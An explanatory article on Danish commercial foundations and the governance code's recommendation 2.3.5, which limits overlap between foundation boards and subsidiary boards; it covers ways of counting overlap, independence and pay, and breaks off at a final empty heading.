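# The Danish recommendation on overlap between foundation boards and company boards

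## Danish foundations that own companies

Foundations control many of Denmark's largest companies, including the drug maker Novo Nordisk, the brewer Carlsberg and the shipping group Maersk. A commercial foundation (*erhvervsdrivende fond* in Danish, also called an "industrial" or "enterprise" foundation in English) is a self-owning body, without members or shareholders, that runs or controls a business. It has a board of directors but no general meeting of owners that could elect or dismiss the board. These foundations have had a national code of governance since 2014. Recommendation 2.3.5 of the code is that a majority of a foundation's directors should not also sit on the board or in the management of the companies the foundation controls.

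### Charter, purpose and control

The Commercial Foundations Act opens by defining a commercial foundation as a legal person whose assets the founder has irrevocably given up (*Bekendtgørelse af lov om erhvervsdrivende fonde*, consolidated text of March 2025, Retsinformation). The assets serve one or more purposes fixed in the charter, a management independent of the founder controls them, and nobody outside the foundation owns them. The *FAQ* of the Center for Corporate Governance at Copenhagen Business School compares these foundations to irrevocable trusts, their nearest equivalent in common law, although a Danish foundation has its own legal personality, board and accounts.

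A foundation is commercial if it sells goods or services, sells or lets property, or controls a company, unless the business is small in scope or an insignificant part of the foundation's wealth. A foundation that controls a company is the parent of a corporate group, and the company is its subsidiary.

Charters usually combine a business purpose with a grant-making purpose. Rasmussen (2026), in *Erhvervsdrivende fonde og deres betydning for Danmark*, notes that a charter normally obliges the foundation to keep a particular company and look after its survival. The foundation spends its share of the company's dividends on research, culture, social work or other purposes the founder chose. Some charters also provide for employees or for the founder's family. The board may interpret an old purpose in light of present needs, but it can change the purpose only with the consent of the Danish Business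 Authority, which supervises commercial foundations.

Carlsberg is probably the oldest case. The brewer J.C. Jacobsen set up the Carlsberg Foundation in 1876 and left it his property in his will, and the foundation took over the brewery in 1888. *Den danske fondsmodel* (Læssø and Hyllegaard, 2026), a book that the Carlsberg Foundation published in August 2026 for its 150th anniversary, reports that people close to Jacobsen already doubted whether a board could hold to the founder's purpose over time. The Novo Nordisk Foundation dates from 1924, and the A.P. Møller Foundation, which controls Maersk, dates from 1953. Founders still choose this form, though less often than before. *Ny milliardfond på vej* (Vestergaard, 2026) reported in September that Niels Peter Louis-Hansen, an heir to the medical-device maker Coloplast, would give his shares to a new commercial foundation.

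A foundation can control a company without owning all of it. The foundations behind Novo Nordisk, Carlsberg and Maersk share ownership with stock market investors, and the foundation behind the drug maker LEO Pharma shares it with outside financial investors. Listed companies of this type often have two classes of shares with different voting weights. For example, if each A share carries ten votes and each B share one, a foundation that owns a quarter of the capital, all in A shares, has about 77 percent of the votes when other investors hold only B shares. For every 100 shares, the foundation has 250 votes and the other investors have 75.

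### Number and economic weight

Denmark has about 1,400 commercial foundations. Many are small and own little more than a rental property, a day-care centre or a museum. Thomsen (2026), in *Hvad viser forskningen om den danske fondsmodel som ejerform?*, estimates that fewer than half of them, perhaps 400 to 500, own companies. The paper also estimates that about 100 large foundations account for more than 95 percent of the economic activity.

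According to Rasmussen, who heads the foundations' knowledge centre Fondenes Videnscenter, foundations controlled 1,310 Danish companies in 2023, or 0.3 percent of all private companies. Her count includes companies under philanthropic associations, which have members and so are not legally foundations. Together, the companies produced 18 percent of the private sector's value added and 24 percent of its exports. They employed 9 percent of its workers and accounted for 41 percent of its spending on in-house research and development. The twenty largest produced 88 percent of the group's value added and 93 percent of its exports, so a bad year at one or two of them would be visible in the national figures.

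Thomsen's figures are lower, at a little over 12 percent of value added and 6 percent of employment, because he measures against the whole economy rather than just the private sector. He also estimates that foundation-owned companies make up more than half the value of the Danish stock market. Commercial foundations accounted for 71.3 percent of the DKK 27.5 billion that Danish foundations committed to public-benefit purposes in 2024, according to Danmarks Statistik's *Fonde uddeler 27,5 mia. kr. til almennyttige formål* (2025).

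### Two boards

When a foundation controls a company, the foundation's board acts as the controlling owner and the company's board directs the business. Some foundations control the company through a wholly owned holding company.

A foundation's charter determines who appoints its board. In many foundations, the sitting directors elect new members. In others, an outside party has the right to appoint some or all of the directors. The law also requires at least three directors and bars the founder and the founder's family from together holding a majority (Ørberg, Lilja and Hansen, *Denmark Legal Environment for Philanthropy in Europe 2024*, 2024).

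Removing a foundation director is much harder than appointing one. According to the Danish Committee on Foundation Governance's code, *Anbefalinger for god Fondsledelse* (2025), a director may resign at any time, but only the foundation authority can dismiss one during a term. Colleagues who have lost confidence in a director can try to persuade the director to resign, ask the authority to step in, or wait for the term to end and appoint someone else if the charter lets them. The wait may be long, because the Committee recommends terms of two to four years.

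Shareholders elect the company board at the general meeting, except for any seats that employees fill, so a foundation with most of the votes decides the result. It can also vote out a company director it no longer trusts. Lene Skole, chief executive of the Lundbeck Foundation, told Læssø and Hyllegaard that it would be naive to deny this power, since a foundation can determine who sits on the company board and what the strategy looks like.

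The foundation's directors may also appoint some of themselves to the company board. In 2026 Lars Rebien Sørensen chaired both the Novo Nordisk Foundation and Novo Nordisk, while Carlsberg's foundation and company had different chairs, Majken Schultz and Henrik Poulsen. However, the law bars a foundation's chair and deputy chair from being executives of a subsidiary at the same time, as the accounting firm BDO explains in *Erhvervsdrivende fonde*.

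### Engaged ownership

The Committee calls a foundation's active role as owner "engaged ownership". Under the code, a foundation contributes to the management of its companies by choosing company directors, voting its shares and providing a stable base for the companies' long-term development. Its board must follow that development continuously and make sure the necessary dialogue with the company boards takes place. It should also have a view on how the companies pay their directors and executives.

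Ørberg and colleagues report that, according to the explanatory remarks to the Act, commercial foundations must engage actively in the subsidiaries they control. A foundation board that only collected dividends would therefore fall short of its duty. It is less clear how much a board should do beyond voting and making appointments, and foundations have developed their own practices. Mads Krogsgaard Thomsen, chief executive of the Novo Nordisk Foundation, described to Læssø and Hyllegaard a couple of "engaged ownership" meetings a year with the company's chief executive and part of its management. The meetings cover, among other things, whether the foundation's support for Danish research and education can help justify keeping the company's research headquarters in Denmark.

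The foundation's role at Carlsberg is most visible in large decisions. Jacob Aarup-Andersen, the brewer's chief executive, said that the company had bought the drinks maker Britvic with the foundation's full backing, and he doubted that a chief executive with widely scattered shareholders would have dared to. He was speaking in his main shareholder's anniversary book, so his praise should be treated with some caution. But the example does show that an engaged owner gives management someone to consult before a very large commitment, with enough votes to settle the matter.

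### The missing owners

A company's owners usually watch its directors because the owners' money is at stake. Thomsen points out that a foundation has no such owners. The foundation's directors do not own the company, do not receive its profits and normally cannot gain by selling it. By traditional economic reasoning, this should be a weakness.

In a foundation-owned company, the executives answer to the company board, which answers to the foundation board. There is no private party above the foundation board that can replace its directors. Investors in a listed company can question its management and sell their shares if they dislike the answers, and Poulsen considers this pressure a strength of the listed form. But these investors cannot outvote a foundation that holds most of the votes, and they have no vote on who sits on the foundation board. Beneficiaries of the foundation's grants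 also have little power, since they generally have no standing to sue foundation directors for damages, according to Ørberg and colleagues. That right belongs to the board itself, the foundation authority, the founder and anyone to whom the charter gives a special interest.

The foundation board is thus the last private check on the company. It must also monitor itself, which Skole calls the drawback of the model. In its code, the Committee similarly asks for a board independent enough to exercise self-control and review past decisions impartially. If the same people fill both boards, they are largely reviewing their own work when they check the company.

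### The foundation authority

Only the state has authority over a foundation's board. The foundation authority is normally the Danish Business Authority (*Erhvervsstyrelsen*), whose director, Katrine Winding, told Læssø and Hyllegaard that the agency is "in a way" the foundations' general meeting. The agency has wider powers over foundations than over other businesses. It can remove directors who break the rules, appoint a director when the procedure in the charter fails, and reduce directors' pay. A foundation board needs the agency's approval to amend the charter or to take a decision that might endanger the foundation's existence.

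The comparison with a general meeting is limited, because shareholders may dismiss a director over poor results or a strategy they dislike, whereas the authority needs a legal ground. Winding herself speaks of removal "in special cases". A bill that the business minister introduced in June 2026, *Forslag til Lov om ændring af lov om erhvervsdrivende fonde* (2026), would require directors to leave if, for example, they were bankrupt, did not meet the charter's requirements, had acted in a way that made them unworthy of the post, or had proved unfit for it. The authority could remove those who did not leave. The bill does not list poor commercial judgement as a ground, although it is arguable whether "unfit" could cover it.

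The authority also spends little effort on the foundations that matter most to the economy. Winding says that it finds problems mainly in small foundations, where one lawyer may fill almost every role, including executive and director. These problems typically concern confused roles, conflicts of interest and pay, he says. About 80 percent of the authority's work in this field begins with an application or a question from a foundation. A large foundation's own board mostly has to judge whether the foundation is a good owner of a large company.

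### How the code came about

Until 1985 Denmark had no special legislation for commercial foundations, and founders could arrange them much as they liked. In 1984 parliament passed a first Act, which introduced requirements on capital, management and supervision. The present code goes back to a government committee on commercial foundations, Erhvervsfondsudvalget, which issued draft recommendations in December 2012. Item 1.3.5 of that draft already contained the rule on overlapping directors and its exception for wholly owned holding companies.

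Parliament then replaced the Act with Act no. 712 of 25 June 2014, which took effect on 1 January 2015. According to the legal treatise *Fondenes retsforhold*, the new Act brought the rules closer to company law, with more openness and stricter demands on management. One part came into force early. According to NJORD Law Firm, the Business Authority took over from another agency, Civilstyrelsen, as the authority for all commercial foundations on 1 December 2014. The Act also provided for a standing committee to write recommendations on governance, and section 60 requires every foundation board to report on how it deals with them.

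The Danish Committee on Foundation Governance (*Komitéen for god Fondsledelse*) is independent, though the minister appoints its members and the Business Authority provides its secretariat. Its code is soft law, which means a board may depart from a recommendation if it explains why and what it does instead.

The Committee issued the first edition in December 2014 and a second in June 2020. The current edition is dated 20 December 2024 and applies to financial years that begin on or after 1 January 2025. According to *Justerede anbefalinger for god fondsledelse 2025* (2025), an article in a Nordic company-law journal, the Committee kept the earlier principles in this edition and added two recommendations. One concerns disclosure of a foundation's dealings with companies connected to its management. Under the other, the chair and deputy chair should be elected every year. The Committee also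 stated explicitly that at least a third of a foundation's directors should be independent.

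## What the recommendation says and how to count overlap

Under recommendation 2.3.5, most of a commercial foundation's directors should not also sit on the board of directors or the executive board of the foundation's subsidiaries, unless the subsidiary is a wholly owned pure holding company. In a comment on the recommendation in *Anbefalinger for god Fondsledelse*, the Committee explains that it wants "a certain distance" between the foundation board and the boards of the companies that run the business. It adds that no single governance model is right for every foundation, and that each board should keep reviewing the one it has chosen.

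To apply the recommendation, a foundation's board has to decide whom to count and at which companies. In some foundations, that decision determines whether the board follows it.

### Who counts, and at which companies

"Board of directors or executive board" translates *bestyrelsen eller direktionen*. In a Danish company, the board of directors normally sets the strategy and supervises the executive board, which runs the day-to-day business. A foundation director is therefore an overlapping director if they chair the company, sit on its board as an ordinary member or work as its chief executive. A foundation director who only holds a more junior job in the company, or advises it for a fee, does not count because they belong to neither body.

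The words "at the same time" (*samtidig*) exclude past posts. A chief executive who leaves the company in March and joins the foundation board in April does not count as an overlap, although under recommendation 2.4.1 that person would not be independent until three years had passed.

Some Danish companies have a supervisory board (*tilsynsråd*) instead of a board of directors. The Committee includes supervisory board seats among the posts that foundation directors should disclose under recommendation 2.3.4, but it does not mention them in 2.3.5. Read literally, the limit in 2.3.5 does not cover a foundation director who sits on a subsidiary's supervisory board. A foundation would still do better to count that person, because the Committee wants distance between the two boards.

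Of the people at the foundation, only directors count toward the limit. The foundation can put its chief executive or other staff on the company board without affecting the count, unless they are also foundation directors.

A company that the foundation controls only indirectly also counts as a subsidiary, since the comment applies the recommendation to an operating company below an exempt holding company. Recommendation 2.3.5 does not cover associated companies, in which the foundation has significant influence but not control, although several neighbouring recommendations do.

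### The exemption for pure holding companies

A foundation and its pure holding company can have identical boards without breaching 2.3.5. The Committee's reason is that a holding company of this type has no operations of its own, so complete overlap does not carry the same risk. The limit still applies in full between the foundation and the operating company below the holding company, where there is a business for the foundation board to supervise.

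LEO Foundation's *Recommendations on foundation governance* (2026), for example, reports that all of the foundation's directors sit on the board of LEO Holding, which the foundation owns outright, but that only one of the seven directors it counts sits on the board of the drug maker LEO Pharma.

A company must meet two conditions to be exempt. First, the foundation must own all of it. If outside investors hold even a small stake in the holding company, the foundation's directors may not hold more seats on its board than the limit allows. The Committee gives no separate reason for this condition, but a plausible one is that the outside investors' interests may differ from the foundation's.

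Second, the company must be a holding company in the proper sense (*egentligt*), which the Committee defines as having no independent operating activities beyond owning the companies beneath it. A wholly owned company that lets out buildings is not exempt, however small it is. The comment contains no test for a wholly owned company that holds the shares in the main business and also manages a large investment portfolio. This could be called ownership, since the company only holds securities. But the argument for the exemption is much weaker if the company has its own investment staff, strategy and risk limits, because the foundation board then has something to supervise.

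### From the 2012 draft to the 2025 edition

The recommendation has hardly changed since it was drafted in 2012. Erhvervsfondsudvalget proposed then, in item 1.3.5, that most foundation directors should not also be members of management (*ledelsesmedlemmer*) in a subsidiary.

In the first edition of the code, the Committee moved the item to 2.3.5 and replaced "members of management" with the board of directors or the executive board. The new wording appears in both the English text in Bikuben Foundation's *Recommendations on foundation governance* and the Danish text in Elsass Fonden's *Redegørelse for god fondsledelse*. It removed a possible doubt about whether "management" included senior managers who do not sit on the executive board. Otherwise the change probably made little difference, since the Committee says elsewhere in the current code that the people who take part in a company's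 management are the members of these two bodies.

Deloitte's *Adjusted Recommendations on Foundation Governance*, a summary of the 2020 edition, lists no change to recommendation 2.3.5. Elsass Fonden's *Lovpligtig redegørelse for god fondsledelse, jf. årsregnskabslovens § 77 a* (2021) gives the sentence in the same words as the 2025 edition. The Committee has thus had two chances to tighten the limit or clarify how to count overlap, and it left the sentence unchanged both times. It has made more changes to the recommendations on independence, pay and disclosure.

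The 2012 committee also wanted the Act itself to ban subsidiaries from appointing directors to the foundation's board and to ban a subsidiary's executive from chairing the foundation (Erhvervsfondsudvalget, 2012). The second ban is now in force. Both proposals concern a company gaining power over the foundation that controls it. The committee left the more common case, in which ordinary foundation directors sit on the company board, to a recommendation.

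### Deriving the limit

Suppose that a foundation board has *n* directors and that *k* of them overlap. The remaining *n − k* directors must be a majority, which means more than half:

*n − k > n/2*, and therefore *k < n/2*.

On a board of *n* directors, at most ceil(*n/2*) − 1 may overlap, which is the largest whole number below *n/2*. Here "ceil" means rounding up to a whole number if necessary. For a board of five, *n/2* is 2.5, which rounds up to 3, so at most two directors may overlap. For a board of six, *n/2* is 3, so the limit is again two. The limit is three for a board of seven and four for a board of nine.

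An even split therefore fails, because if three of six directors overlap, the other three are not a majority. This follows from the more natural reading of the sentence, in Danish as in English, that a majority of the board must be people who do not hold the second post. A more generous reading is that overlapping directors must not themselves be a majority, in which case three of six would pass. The two readings give different results only when the foundation board has an even number of members.

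A foundation that expands its board from five directors to six gains no room for another overlapping director. A board can also exceed the limit without appointing anyone. If three of seven directors overlap and one of the other four resigns, three of six overlap, and the foundation doesn't follow the recommendation again until it fills the seat. Since the governance report covers the same period as the annual accounts, a board that was over the limit for several months should arguably mention it, even if it was back within the limit by year-end.

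### Several subsidiaries

The limit is harder to apply when a foundation controls more than one operating company. Suppose a foundation has seven directors and three subsidiaries, and a different pair of its directors sits on each subsidiary's board. Six of the seven directors then sit on some subsidiary's board, twice as many as the limit allows. But only two of them sit on any one subsidiary's board, which is within the limit.

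The Danish text uses *dattervirksomhed(er)*, "subsidiary(ies)", which fits both ways of counting. The literal wording seems to favour a pooled count, in which a director who sits on the board of any subsidiary counts as overlapping. The exemption favours counting each subsidiary separately, because it concerns a particular company, and a board can apply it only by looking at its subsidiaries one at a time.

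The purpose of the rule does not settle how to count overlap either. If the aim is for most foundation directors to judge each company from the outside, the foundation in the example meets it, since five of its seven directors have no seat on the board of the company under discussion. But when the foundation board decides which company should receive more capital, six of the seven sit on a company's board and may argue for that company. They may also be reluctant to criticise one another's companies.

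Some foundations count company by company. The Carlsberg Foundation's *Good foundation governance* (2026) states that the foundation follows the recommendation for the brewer Carlsberg A/S, where two of its five directors sit on the board, but not for six other subsidiaries whose boards are identical to its own. Separate counts are more informative for this foundation, because a pooled count would give five of five and hide that three of the five directors have no seat at the brewer, the company most readers care about.

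A cautious board can use the pooled count. It includes every overlapping director at each company, so a foundation that passes the pooled test also passes at every company, though the reverse is not always true. A director who sits on three subsidiary boards still counts once in the pooled count, because the recommendation is about people, not seats. If the two methods give different answers, the foundation should publish both figures.

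### Employee-elected directors

In some foundations, employees elect part of the board. LEO Foundation leaves these directors out of its count when it reports one overlapping director out of seven. The Committee tells boards to leave them out in recommendation 2.4.1, on independence, but gives no such instruction in recommendation 2.3.5.

On the wording alone, a board should count employee-elected members, because they have a vote on the foundation board and the Committee excluded them explicitly where it wanted to. The argument for leaving them out is that neither the foundation board nor an outside appointing party chooses them. If employees elect the same colleague to both the foundation board and the company board, the foundation can do little about it.

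The choice can change the result in either direction. Suppose that a foundation has seven ordinary directors and three whom employees have elected:

- Four of the seven ordinary directors overlap, and none of the employee-elected ones do. If the foundation leaves the employees' directors out, four of seven overlap and it fails. If it includes them, four of ten overlap and it passes.
- Three of the seven ordinary directors overlap, and so do two of the employee-elected ones. Without the employees' directors, three of seven overlap and the foundation passes. With them, five of ten overlap, and it fails because of the even split.

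An employee of the company who sits on the foundation board, but not on the company's board or executive board, does not count as an overlap under either method. The Committee's comment on 2.3.5 does not cover employee-elected directors or several subsidiaries. For further questions, the code refers boards to the FAQ on the Committee's website.

### What the limit leaves free

Recommendation 2.3.5 limits overlap as a share of the foundation board but sets no limit as a share of the company board. On a foundation board of nine, four directors may also sit on the company board. If the company board has seven seats, those four are a majority. They can decide the company's strategy and dismiss its chief executive without any other director's support, and the foundation can still report that it follows the recommendation.

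A foundation can also exceed the limit when its directors hold fewer than a quarter of the company's board seats, for example if two of its three directors sit on a company board of nine. The measure makes sense if the concern is whether the foundation board can supervise the company, but it is a poor measure of how free the company board is to disagree with its owner.

The limit also counts a chair as one person, like any other director, so the same person can chair both boards, as Lars Rebien Sørensen did at the Novo Nordisk Foundation and Novo Nordisk in 2026. A chair who plans the meetings of both boards and speaks for both has more influence than an ordinary member, even though each counts as one person. Whether an overlapping director is the chair may therefore matter more than whether a second director overlaps.

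The recommendation concerns board membership, not attendance, but attendance can matter too. If four of nine directors overlap and two of the other five miss a meeting, the overlapping directors are a majority of those present, four out of seven.

### Independence is a separate test

The code treats independence and overlap as separate questions, so a director can sit on both boards and still be independent, or have no seat at the company and not be independent. The 2012 committee had already separated the two in its full report, *fremtidens regulering af erhvervsdrivende fonde*, which covers independence in one section and shared posts, called *dobbeltposter* ("double posts"), in the next (Erhvervsfondsudvalget, 2012).

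Under recommendation 2.4.1, at least a third of a foundation's directors, not counting employee-elected ones, should be independent. The Committee lists ties that normally rule this out. The list covers people who have been executives or senior employees of the foundation, or of an important subsidiary or associated company, in the past three years. It also covers people who have had a significant business relationship with any of these bodies in the past year, or who have worked for the external auditor, as an employee or partner, in the past three years. A director stops being independent after twelve years on the board. The list also includes founders, major donors, close relatives of people who are not independent, directors whose own family the foundation exists to support, and managers of organisations that regularly exchange substantial donations with the foundation.

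A seat on a subsidiary's board is not on the list. The Committee lets each foundation board consider whether a director who also sits on the board of an important subsidiary or associated company can count as independent. Pure holding companies are exempt here too. The board should put substance over form, and consider both how independent the director is and how independent he or she appears to others.

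One item on the list may indirectly rule out some overlapping directors. A person is not independent if, within the past five years, they received "larger" remuneration from the foundation, a subsidiary or an associated company in any role other than foundation director. A company board fee seems to count, and at a large listed company it could be substantial. But the Committee left the status of overlapping directors to each board's judgement, so it probably did not think that an ordinary director's fee always disqualifies them. A board that calls such a director independent should be able to explain why the fee is not "larger" remuneration.

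The Committee has tightened recommendation 2.4.1 over time. In its 2012 draft it asked for "a share" of independent directors, and in the first edition, as the Bikuben Foundation reproduces it, for "an appropriate proportion". The current edition states the one-third share explicitly and has slightly higher numbers for several board sizes. The table lists these numbers beside the overlap limit for boards without employee-elected directors.

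| Directors on the foundation board | Most who may overlap (2.3.5) | Fewest independent, 2014 edition | Fewest independent, 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 8 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 9 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 11 | 5 | 3 | 4 |

A foundation can follow both recommendations without having any director who is both independent and free of a post at the company. On a board of nine, for example, four directors might overlap and the other five might each have served for more than twelve years, which means they are not independent. The foundation follows 2.3.5 because those five have no seat at the company, and it also follows 2.4.1 if the board judges three of the four overlapping directors to be independent. Of the board sizes in the table, only a board of four rules this out, because at least two of its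 directors must be independent and at most one may overlap.

The Act separately requires management to be independent of the founder, and the Committee warns that its list does not apply to this legal test. According to papers from the Folketinget, the Danish parliament, a board normally meets the requirement if about a third of its members hold an independent position that guarantees their impartiality, or if an impartial body outside the foundation appoints them. Other papers from the Folketinget describe how the Business Authority has come to demand more independent directors on large boards, in both existing and new foundations. The legal test concerns founders who try to keep control of what they gave away, so a director can easily pass it and still sit on the board of every company in the group.

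### Pay and shares

An overlapping director usually receives two fees, one from the foundation and one from the company. Under recommendation 3.1.1, any fee to a foundation director should be fixed, and the Committee notes that the foundation may pay only for work done in the foundation. The company should pay for work on its own board.

In its comments to 3.1.1, the Committee adds that an overlapping director should not receive a bonus or other incentive pay from the subsidiary, because it could set the director's personal interests against the foundation's purpose and long-term interests. For example, a director with a bonus tied to this year's profit would have a reason to oppose an investment that pays off in ten years, and would vote on it on both boards. The foundation's directors and executives should also not receive any pay in shares of its subsidiaries.

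These two pieces of advice carry less weight than the recommendation itself, because a foundation board has to report on each recommendation but not on the comments. When the 2020 edition appeared, Deloitte wrote that the comments serve only to inspire the board's work. A foundation that pays its own directors a fixed fee can therefore report that it follows 3.1.1 even if one of them earns a bonus at the company, and it does not have to explain the bonus publicly.

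The advice concerns shares given as pay. It does not stop a director from buying shares in the company, which could create much the same conflict. For such purchases, the code relies on disclosure. Under recommendation 2.3.4, the foundation should state each year whether each director owns shares, options, warrants or similar instruments in its subsidiaries or associated companies. The Committee added this item after the first edition, and Elsass Fonden's 2021 report already includes it. But the foundation need only state whether a director owns shares, so a reader cannot tell how large the holding is.

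Under Recommendation 3.1.2, the annual accounts should give more detail, showing the total each director and executive receives from the foundation, its subsidiaries and its associated companies, broken down by item and including pay for any other work. The Committee wants these figures in the accounts because the auditor checks the accounts. The 2012 draft covered only companies within the group, and associated companies were added later. For a director who sits on both boards, the figures show how much of the person's income from the group depends on the company seat. They also help an outsider judge whether the fee counts as "larger" under the independence list.

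The same recommendation on board composition, 2.3.4, is the most useful for checking the count. Under it, foundations should list each director's other management posts, in Denmark and abroad, and state whether the board regards the director as independent. With that list and the names of the subsidiaries, a reader can work out the overlap under either method.

### Related-party deals and the choice of chair

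Recommendation 2.2.3, one of the two added in 2025, covers a foundation's deals with companies connected to its management. Under it, the foundation should disclose how the company is connected, what kind of deal it was and the amount, even if the deal was on market terms. This applies only to material deals, although several trivial ones may be material together.

A company is connected if a foundation director or executive, or that person's spouse or partner, takes part in running it, belongs to its management or holds at least 5 percent of its votes or shares. It is also connected if a parent, child, sibling or other relative in direct line belongs to its management or has such a holding. Board members count as management, so a subsidiary becomes a connected company as soon as one foundation director joins its board. The recommendation then covers any loan or lease between the foundation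 and that subsidiary.

A June 2026 bill would move the Act in the same direction. *Forslag til Lov om ændring af lov om erhvervsdrivende fonde* would add a section 59 a defining a foundation's related parties, and would rewrite a section of the accounting law to require the foundation to report its dealings with them, including outstanding balances and write-downs. All subsidiaries and associated companies would be related parties, whether or not any directors overlap. But Lidegaard (2026), in *Skriftlig fremsættelse*, his written statement to parliament as minister, presented the bill mainly as a way to lighten the burden on commercial foundations.

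Eisenberg (2026), in *Fonde får friere tøjler*, reported on 6 September that parliament had just amended the law on commercial foundations, effective that month. The changes he described, more freedom over grants and a new duty of disclosure, match those in the bill. A partner at the accounting firm PwC told him that the disclosure duty risked causing confusion and needless bureaucracy.

Recommendation 2.3.6, the other addition of 2025, concerns the yearly election of the chair and any deputy chair. Re-election is allowed, but the Committee wants the board to make an active choice each time. If the foundation's chair also chairs the company, the board can use each election to consider whether the arrangement still works. Board members cannot dismiss a fellow director, but after at most a year they can elect someone else as chair, and the former chair can stay on as an ordinary member.

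### When a director must stand aside

Unlike disclosure, which informs the public after a decision, the rule on standing aside applies while the board is making it. Under the bill's version of section 51, a member of the foundation's management may not take part in discussing an agreement between the foundation and that member, or a lawsuit against that member. The same applies to agreements with third parties and lawsuits against them if the member has a material interest in the matter that could conflict with the foundation's.

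A seat on the company board is not automatically such an interest. If the foundation leases a building to its subsidiary, a director on both boards owes duties to both sides, and a cautious board would ask that director to leave the room. Whether the law requires this depends on how much the director stands to gain or lose. The case is clearer if the foundation is considering a claim for damages against the company's directors, because the director on both boards may be one of the defendants.

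As an owner, a foundation board mostly makes decisions that involve neither agreements nor lawsuits, such as how to vote at the company's general meeting, whether to keep the company's chair, and what to think of the strategy. The wording of section 51 does not prevent overlapping directors from taking part in any of these decisions, even those about their own performance at the company.

In a comment to recommendation 2.6.2, the Committee advises that an executive who sits on the foundation board should not take part when the board evaluates the foundation's executives. The code has no equivalent advice for overlapping directors when the foundation board evaluates a company. A foundation can adopt such a practice itself. The limit in 2.3.5 makes this feasible, because if the foundation counts all its directors and stays within the limit, more than half of the board remains after every director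 who also sits on that company's board has left.

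## Why the code asks for distance, and what the data show

The Committee gives its reasons for limiting overlap in only a few sentences, in the comment on recommendation 2.3.5 in *Anbefalinger for god Fondsledelse*. Written out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. A foundation has interests as an owner, and its board must look after them. This includes control of the company and its management.
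2. The company's directors and executives make the decisions that the foundation board is supposed to check.
3. If the same people fill both boards, they check their own decisions.
4. The foundation therefore needs to separate the two roles and, to some extent, the people who hold them.

The Committee states the premise and conclusion of this argument but not the steps between them. It also writes that "only" a certain distance makes the necessary separation possible, which is a strong claim because the same comment goes on to say that every arrangement has advantages and disadvantages and that no single model is right. The two statements are compatible if the Committee thinks distance is necessary for good supervision but accepts that some foundations have reasons to tolerate weaker supervision.

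Few people object when a family that owns and runs a business checks its own decisions, because the family loses its own money if it decides badly. Foundation directors have no such stake, so the argument for separating the two boards depends on foundations having no owners.

### Why directors judge their own company poorly

*Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2013), a study of Danish foundation-owned companies, gives the fullest account of why distance might help. It builds on the economists Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen's argument that an organisation should separate the people who propose and carry out decisions from the people who approve them and monitor the results. In an ordinary company, these are the executives and the board. A foundation adds another board above the company board, which it can monitor only if the two have different members.

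Managers naturally try to persuade the people above them, and they have more chances to persuade directors they meet often. A more distant foundation board has less contact with the managers and is more likely to judge them by results. Directors are also prone to overconfidence, groupthink and attachment to plans they have already approved. For example, if a company board buys a competitor in March and the same people assess the purchase as the foundation board in November, they have a reason to conclude that it is going well.

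Distance may also change how directors see their job. A foundation director who is not on the company board may come to think like an owner, or what Hansmann and Thomsen call a "virtual owner", while a director on both boards may still think like a company insider in the foundation's meetings. Lobbying and bias explain only why a distant board might judge better. This change in outlook could also help explain why foundation directors make an effort at all when they have no money at stake.

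At some foundations the two boards are identical and the foundation has no staff or office of its own. The same people act sometimes for the company and sometimes for the foundation. Hansmann and Thomsen point out that such a company might as well be a nonprofit corporation with no foundation above it. Separate agendas and minutes would at least record which board decided what, but they would not provide a second opinion.

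### What a majority without company seats can do

The limit matters most when the foundation board disagrees with the company board. Suppose a foundation holds most of the votes in a company. The foundation's board decides by simple majority, and four of its nine directors also sit on the company board. After several bad years, the other five want to replace the company board. They win five to four even if all the overlapping directors vote against them. If five directors overlapped, the other four would need at least one of those five to vote to replace the company board.

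The five have no votes to spare, however. On a board of *n* directors, a majority takes floor(*n*/2) + 1 votes, where "floor" means rounding down to a whole number. If *k* directors overlap, the others have *n − k* votes, so the number they can afford to lose is

*n − k − floor(n/2) − 1*.

If four of a foundation's nine directors also sit on the company board, the other five must all vote together to have a majority. If one of them sides with the company, the company's directors win. With only two overlapping directors, the other seven could lose two votes and still have a majority. A foundation board of any size has no votes to spare at the largest overlap the code allows, so a foundation that wants to be able to act against the company board should stay well below that limit.

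A majority may also matter for the quorum, the number of directors who must take part for a decision to be valid. If a foundation with nine directors needs more than half of them for a quorum, at least five must take part. When four overlapping directors stand aside because of a conflict of interest, the other five can still decide, but if five stood aside, the remaining four could not. Even with only four overlapping directors, a single absence among the other five would leave the board without a quorum. If the charter required two-thirds of the directors, or six out of nine, all five together would be too few.

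The quorum matters less often than the vote, because the law does not make overlapping directors stand aside from most decisions about the company.

### The case for some overlap and the case for none

A foundation director who also sits on the company board learns things about the business that are hard to learn from outside. The foundation's other directors mostly see what management has prepared for them. The overlapping director has also heard which options the company board rejected and how confident the executives sounded when someone questioned their forecast. This director may notice trouble months before it shows in the accounts, although there are limits on what he or she may pass on if the company is listed.

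Hansmann and Thomsen expected from the start that too much distance would be harmful. They remark that a foundation board whose members live and meet in Tahiti would be unlikely to govern a Danish company well. Overlap can also bring information and values from the foundation to the company. A foundation director on the company board can explain what the charter requires and what the foundation would not accept, before the company spends a year on a plan its owner will reject.

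A foundation with a single overlapping director may come to depend on that person's version of events. The other directors can outvote that person, but they will find it hard to contradict someone who was at the company's board meeting. This is an argument for two overlapping directors, or for none and getting information in other ways. The code suggests regular dialogue between the boards and telling new foundation directors about major projects and risks in the subsidiaries. A large foundation can also employ its own analysts.

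There is also a legal argument for complete separation. A foundation director must serve the foundation's interests alone, and according to Hansmann and Thomsen, the Danish authorities have prosecuted some foundation directors for favouring the operating company at the foundation's expense. A director who does not sit on the company's board is less likely to confuse the foundation's interests with the company's. Those interests conflict most when the company wants to keep cash that the foundation could spend on grants.

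The majority threshold is a compromise between these positions. It allows as many overlapping directors as possible while leaving the other directors enough votes to prevail if they agree. It also adjusts to the size of the board, and outsiders can check it with a list of names. A complete ban would burden small foundations, which would need two full sets of directors for what may be a modest business. The Committee's code covers all commercial foundations regardless of size, so a stricter rule would probably have led to many more explanations for non-compliance without adding much distance between the boards.

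One or two overlapping directors would be enough to keep most foundation boards informed, but the code allows four on a board of nine, so the threshold is not a compromise between keeping the boards separate and keeping the foundation informed.

### When the law required overlap

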